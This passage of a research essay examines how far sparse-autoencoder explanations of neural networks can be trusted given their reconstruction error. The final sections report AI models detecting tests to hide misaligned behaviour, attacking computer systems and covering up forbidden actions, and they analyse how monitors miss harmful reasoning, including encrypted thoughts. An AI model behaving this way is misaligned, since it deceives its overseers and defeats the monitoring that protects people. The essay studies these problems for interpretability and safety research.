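| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
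| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The last two values are far above $\ln 50{,}277\approx10.8$, the maximum divergence for a model that gives all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. So the search made the model much worse than random guessing by removing only pieces marked as unimportant. The table also shows that a failed attack proves little, since a researcher who stopped after 20 steps would have missed most of the damage.

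This result refutes the claim that the unimportant pieces don't matter in any combination, but not the weaker claim that the model works reasonably well with all of them removed. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete robustness to such attacks may not be desirable. With almost 9,800 unimportant pieces per token, tiny effects can add up to a large change. If half of the pieces each raise a logit by 0.01 and the other half each lower it by 0.01, removing only the second half raises the logit by about 49. Such an attack may create a computation that the model never performs, rather than reveal a hidden one.

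### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Statisticians face a similar problem when a study omits a variable that might explain its result. They often can't bound the variable's influence, so they use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong that influence would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

A famous case is the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, and some critics suggested that a hidden factor, such as a gene, caused both the smoking and the cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out what this would require. Suppose that smoking has no effect, that the factor multiplies the risk by $R$, and that a share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers have it. The ratio of the two cancer rates is then

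$$\frac{1+p_1(R-1)}{1+p_0(R-1)}$$

This ratio can't exceed either $R$ or $p_1/p_0$, so the hidden factor would have to raise the risk at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody knew of such a factor, and anything that strong would have been hard to miss.

The same question applies to a reconstruction error. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 logits when the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction alone, and the error has length 0.5. To reverse that lead, the error would have to reduce it by more than 3/0.5 = 6 logits per unit of length. If the most influential known latent changes the lead by 2 logits per unit, the error would have to point in a direction more than three times as influential. This doesn't rule out a reversal, but a sceptic would know to look for such a direction.

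Unlike the hidden gene in the statistical comparison, the SAE's error is known for every input that someone has run. For those inputs, a researcher can add the error back and check the answer instead of arguing about plausibility. The calculation is more useful for untested inputs, but there it needs a guaranteed limit on the length of the error, and current limits are too weak. If each of 768 coordinates can be off by 1, the error can have a length of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28. An error that long would need to change the preference by only 0.11 logits per unit of length to reverse it, which many directions could do.

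### Guarantees, assumptions and scale

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reconstruction error | A limit on the variance of any direction that is lost completely, and on how common large errors are | Future inputs resemble the test inputs | GPT-4 |
| Lipschitz chain | A limit on the typical change in the output | A known limit on the sensitivity of the later layers | ResNet-50, near its output |
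| Curvature bound | A limit on how far contributions are from adding up | A known limit on curvature | ResNet-50, near its output |
| Readout distortion | A limit on the change in a chosen family of probes, for the activations measured | Someone refits the probes to the reconstruction | GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, one layer at a time |
| Compact proof | A minimum accuracy over all inputs | A known distribution of inputs | One-layer transformers; a single MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter model |
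| Verification over a region | A limit on the error at every point in the region | The region contains the activations of interest | Gemma 2 2B, one layer at a time |
| Adversarial ablation | A minimum for the worst possible damage | Nothing for the damage it finds, but a failed search proves nothing | A language model with 67 million parameters |
| Sensitivity analysis | The least strength that a hidden factor needs to overturn a conclusion | A simple form for the factor's effect | Statistical studies; the SAE calculation above is only an illustration |

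## Which claims survive a residual that carries signal?

For large language models, the known bounds are mostly too loose to limit what an SAE's error can do, and ablation experiments show that later layers depend on it. Researchers therefore usually have to draw conclusions while an active residual of unknown content remains. How much this matters depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim | Survives if | Usual way to fail |
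|---|---|---|
| Presence | The explained part predicts the information on new data | The label names the wrong thing |
| Effect | Researchers test the edit in the full model, with the residual in place | They describe the effect more broadly than they tested it |
| Contribution | The split is identifiable, and the claim names an input distribution | Another valid split gives a different share |
| Sufficiency | The fidelity error is low on the inputs in question | A small error in the activation causes a large one in the output |
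| Absence | A bound limits what the residual can do on every input that the claim covers | The residual matters on an input, or in a combination, that nobody tried |
| Identity | No limit on the residual is enough | A different set of parts fits equally well |

### An edited classifier

One experiment can illustrate all six. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M. They then trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell nurses from professors by their short biographies. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could fit the data equally well using either cue. It learned to rely mostly on gender.

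Their repair, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how strongly each SAE latent affects the classifier.
2. Have a person inspect the most influential latents and judge which ones have nothing to do with the task.
3. Set those latents to zero. In this experiment there were 55 of them.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the latents still off.

These are the results on balanced test data, where a classifier that ignored gender would match it about half of the time:

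| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The groups are the four combinations of gender and profession. The SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained, depending on the part of the network. Marks and colleagues included this error as separate nodes in their circuits.

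### Reading a signal and editing it

A presence claim holds however large the residual is, because it concerns only the explained part. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so whatever someone can predict from the latents, they can also predict from the activation.

The label on a latent is less reliable. Ma and colleagues, whose theorem explains why sparse codes lose spread-out signals, also tested latents that seem to represent reasoning. In each of 22 setups, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and other text. They then took a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent and inserted them into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the setup. For the remaining latents, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not.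 The latents do help distinguish the two kinds of text, so that presence claim holds, but the claim that they represent reasoning fails.

The gender latents have a milder version of this problem. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a critique of the experiment, 10 of the 55 latents come from the embedding layer, which represents single tokens before the model has processed their context. So some of the information SHIFT removed was about particular words, such as pronouns.

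Presence claims can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Training rewards good reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible description could be wrong, and they checked their findings with independent methods. A finding confirmed this way holds regardless of how much else the description left out.

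Claims about the effect of editing a latent also survive if researchers make the edit in the full model, because the measured effect then includes any response from the residual. SHIFT meets this condition because it sets a latent to zero and leaves the error at that point in place. The edit reduced the classifier's agreement with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, and this result holds whatever the error nodes contain.

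Retraining provides a second check. Gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could have learned to rely on gender again if the error had carried that information in an easily usable form. Instead, its agreement with gender fell further, to 52.0%.

The critique shows that a much simpler method works about as well. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier on an earlier layer gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group. A reply to the critique distinguishes whether a method works as intended from whether it outperforms simpler ones. SHIFT worked as intended but didn't outperform the simpler method. The effect claim therefore holds for these biographies, but the experiment is poor evidence that SHIFT would work where deleting words fails. One advantage of SHIFT is that it can reveal a misleading cue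 nobody had thought to look for.

An effect claim can also be sound while its interpretation remains uncertain. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so nearly everything else in the activation was unexplained. The edit did raise the rate, but showing that the rate rose because the model stopped noticing the tests requires ruling out side effects, which the post calls a core difficulty of such work.

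One way to look for an edit's side effects is to measure something the edit should not change. Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026), removed SAE latents from Gemma-2-9B to reduce stereotypes about race, gender and professions. They also tested whether the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. It remained accurate when they chose the latents by estimated effect on the output.

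### Shares and substitutes

Suppose someone asks how much of SHIFT's improvement comes from the 10 embedding latents. Combining the original results with those in the critique gives these accuracies:

| Latents removed | Accuracy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | – |
| The 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 23.7 points |
| The other 45 | 84% | 22.1 points |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 26.6 points |

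The improvements from removing each group separately add up to 45.8 points, but removing both together gains only 26.6. The embedding latents account for 89% of the total improvement if we remove them first and 17% if we remove them last. The two groups' effects overlap, probably because later layers get much of their information about gender from the embeddings.

Each row supports an effect claim, but a contribution claim needs a rule for dividing the overlap, which functional ANOVA provides. If each group is removed independently with probability 1/2, the average effect of removing the embedding latents is (23.7 + 4.5)/2 = 14.1 points, and that of removing the others is (22.1 + 2.9)/2 = 12.5 points. These averages do add up to 26.6. They would change if one group were more likely to be removed than the other, or if the biographies came from a different population.

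For sufficiency, the most informative results in *Sparse Feature Circuits* come from another task, in which Pythia-70M has to make a verb agree with its subject. Marks and colleagues measured the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's average preference for one verb form over the other, $m(C)$ is the preference when everything outside the circuit takes its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when the whole model does. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's average preference.

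Circuits of latents and error nodes recovered most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, and no number of latents made up for the loss. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The named latents alone are therefore not sufficient for this behaviour. To get a circuit small enough to annotate by hand, Marks and colleagues had to accept a faithfulness of 0.21 in a circuit of 86 nodes.

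Faithfulness also depends on which inputs the averages come from. Marks and colleagues averaged over sentences from the task, so even the empty circuit retains some task information. Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team describes a stricter test in his opinion post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It uses averages over the entire pretraining distribution, so a circuit must supply more of the task information itself to pass.

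In larger models, too, SAE reconstructions have often been poor substitutes for the original activations. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A seemingly small rise in loss can match such a large drop in compute because the last small reductions in loss take most of the compute. The estimate extrapolates from published scaling curves, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cautioned in a reply that the right curve is usually hard to find. He also suggested that SAEs may be useful anyway, which is consistent with the effect claims above.

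### Ruling out everything else

Marks and colleagues also tested what their circuits leave out by removing each circuit and measuring the faithfulness of the rest of the model. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the SAE errors in place. They call this test "completeness", but it doesn't establish an absence claim.

The hospital alert from earlier shows why. Suppose a latent represents the fever and the reconstruction error carries the pulse. The error then determines whether a patient with a fever triggers the alert, even though the alert never goes off without the latent, which makes the rest of the model appear to contribute nothing. The verb experiments suggest a similar dependence, since the model failed without a few of the latents and also failed without the residual-stream errors.

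For the edited classifier, the corresponding claim would be that it no longer uses gender at all. The retraining result makes it unlikely that gender still has a large influence on its predictions for biographies like those in the test set. But the averages can't rule out an influence on unusual biographies, such as those where only a phrase like "mother of two" indicates gender.

Searching the residual for a particular signal and failing to find it doesn't settle the matter either. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features, each of which is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0). The network stores both in one number, $h=f_1-f_2$. A simple decoder can take a positive $h$ to mean that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ to mean the second. It fails only when both are present, so for each feature

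$$R^2=1-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p=0.01$, this is 0.99. A linear probe can't exceed 0.5, however rare the features are. A low probe score may therefore reflect the choice of probe, and the score can fall further when many features share a few dimensions.

Some narrower absence claims can survive. Running the model on its reconstructions can show that the error as a whole doesn't change the answer on any of 1,000 tested prompts. A verified bound can extend this result to a region around those prompts. Claims about every input, or about every combination of removed parts, need much more evidence, as Bushnaq and colleagues' attack on their own decomposition showed.

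### When good reconstruction finds the wrong parts

The other claims become easier to defend as the residual shrinks, but this doesn't hold for identity claims, because two exact descriptions of a model can still break it into different parts.

Suppose a network uses three directions as features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and an SAE's dictionary contains exactly these three. When the first two features are present with strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). The SAE can reconstruct it exactly with the first two latents, or with the third alone at strength $\sqrt2$. A sparsity penalty favours the third because it needs one active latent instead of two. The SAE then identifies the wrong feature, even though its dictionary is correct and the residual is zero. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows more generally that exact reconstruction with a correct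 dictionary does not guarantee that an SAE recovers the underlying variables. The paper's upper bound on the recovery error depends on sparsity and on how much the dictionary's directions overlap, and its lower bound comes from instability between encoder and decoder. A training penalty motivated by the lower bound improved recovery on synthetic and real data.

#### Testing SAEs on known features

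In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (February 2026) measured how many features SAEs recover when the true features are known. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. The size of the residual therefore did not indicate which SAE had recovered the most features.

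Feature frequencies explain much of this. The distribution in the paper implies that the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity. An SAE can reconstruct most of the variance from these features alone and fit some of the rest with directions that match no single feature.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAE types explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them, BatchTopK, found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 features. So an SAE can reconstruct activations moderately well even when almost all of its directions are wrong, and whether this happens can depend on the training method.

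These experiments show that a given reconstruction score doesn't imply that an SAE has found the right features. They don't establish what share of a language model's features an SAE finds, because real features are neither random nor independent, and a residual of 29% is not especially small.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained "soft-frozen" SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, in which every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%, with an interpretability score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. On a test of targeted factual edits, the soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

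The comparison makes the trained SAEs look closer to random than they are. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can move much closer to a real feature than a random direction would be. With completely frozen decoder directions, the explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, but these SAEs still matched fully trained ones in one comparison of how well a single latent identifies a concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a rejection of SAEs.

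The editing result affects how to interpret SHIFT. If latents kept close to random directions can support targeted edits, a successful edit is weak evidence that the latents it changes are the model's own units.

#### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds the units that a model uses, an SAE trained from another random seed should find the same ones. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) tested this on a small transformer trained on arithmetic by matching each direction in one dictionary to the most similar direction in the other and averaging the cosine similarities. Random dictionaries of this size average about 0.30 by chance, because each direction has many candidates to match.

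The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when agreement between seeds was still no better than chance. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. Researchers who stop training once reconstruction looks good may therefore get a dictionary that another run would not reproduce. High agreement early in training may also not last. Restarting inactive latents raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below the level reached without restarts.

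*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result when compute is limited. Reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training brought the dictionaries' directions closer together, but agreement between them on when latents are active and what they do lagged behind.

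Disagreement between runs counts against an identity claim, as it did for Li's graphs, but agreement is only weak evidence for one. In the three-direction example, every run could learn the same dictionary and make the same mistake on the same input.

The dispute over units extends beyond SAEs. Cammarata argues that the apparent superposition in an early image model came mostly from flaws in its architecture, and reports that with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. This would remove one reason for replacing neurons with SAE latents. But ease of interpretation can't settle an identity claim by itself, since the soft-frozen latents were also easy to interpret.

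### Why evidence levels don't form a ladder

Shi and colleagues' six evidence levels are not ordered by how easily a residual undermines the claims at each level. They place functional substitution (sufficiency) below causal deployment (effect), but an effect claim can hold even when a large residual rules out sufficiency.

In the work on Pythia-70M, the latents support a successful edit in one task but can't replace the activations in another. Shi and colleagues allow for this, since they state that the levels describe different commitments and that meeting one level doesn't necessarily imply meeting those below it. Someone who assumed that it did might infer from a successful edit that the latents reproduce the model's behaviour.

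Causal deployment also requires more than an effect claim, because the edit has to work "through the claimed pathway". SHIFT clearly changed the classifier's behaviour, but the evidence that it did so through an abstract representation of gender is weaker, since removing latents for individual words achieved most of the improvement.

The highest level, mechanistic faithfulness, comes closest to testing for a hidden residual. If an unexplained component matters, the explanation should eventually lead to a wrong prediction about an experiment that involves it. If the explanation passes many such tests, a claim that something is absent from the model becomes more credible, but only for the kinds of experiment researchers have tried.

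### Does safety require a complete explanation?

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends proceeding "claim by claim" instead of dismissing whole areas of research. The same approach helps with the dispute over whether partial explanations are good enough, because the two sides are often talking about different claims.

In a post, Gao defends the goal of understanding networks fully. He argues that behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming, that is, pursuing hidden aims while appearing cooperative. He also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model. On this view, a residual matters because the claim that a model is not scheming is an absence claim. Explaining 95% of the activations would not support it if the other 5% could contain those hidden aims.

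Gao concedes that the field is far from this goal. The strongest measures of explanation quality score every existing method at exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao considers this a reason to keep improving, since the weaker measures still leave room for progress.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team draws the opposite practical conclusion. It writes that the approximation error of dictionary learning "shows no signs of going away", and that nobody knows what a lower but nonzero error would imply about what SAEs can do. The team now judges its methods by whether they solve specific problems. By that standard, SAEs have been good at discovering unexpected things inside a model, but classifiers built from their latents mostly did not generalise better to new kinds of data, although the team had predicted they would. Its main example of an incomplete explanation that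 was still useful is the edit to Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in an earlier essay that recent breakthroughs had convinced him interpretability had "a real chance of success". In December 2026 Lindsey said the team had shifted towards nearer-term work partly because there was a growing need to monitor models from the inside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations depend mainly on claims about what a model represented when it acted (presence claims) and what changes its behaviour (effect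 claims).

A monitor's alarm is a presence claim, but anyone who treats the lack of an alarm as a sign of safety is making an absence claim. Suppose that 1% of a model's actions are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of these and never raises a false alarm. When there is no alarm, the chance that an action is harmful falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If the harmful reasoning moves into a part of the activation that the monitor doesn't read, the monitor catches none of the harmful actions, and the chance stays at 1%.

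The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the 90% measured in tests will hold in use. It may hold if future failures resemble the tested ones. It is less likely to hold if developers train or select models against the monitor, because that favours models whose problems the monitor misses. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes this argument, and another adds that a capable model might encrypt its thoughts.

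A third reader doubts that researchers can solve the problem by fully understanding the model. Answering a question about a model perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer, which this reader considers unattainable. Self-repair, where other components compensate for one that a researcher has removed, complicates even approximate arguments.

An unbounded residual means researchers cannot be sure that a model has no hidden aims, but abandoning partial methods would not make them sure either. A monitor can still lower the risk by a measurable amount, as long as researchers keep testing it against behaviour designed to evade it and have other safeguards for what it misses. Anthropic uses its monitors in this limited way. Lindsey reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are already the basis of monitors in production,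 but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
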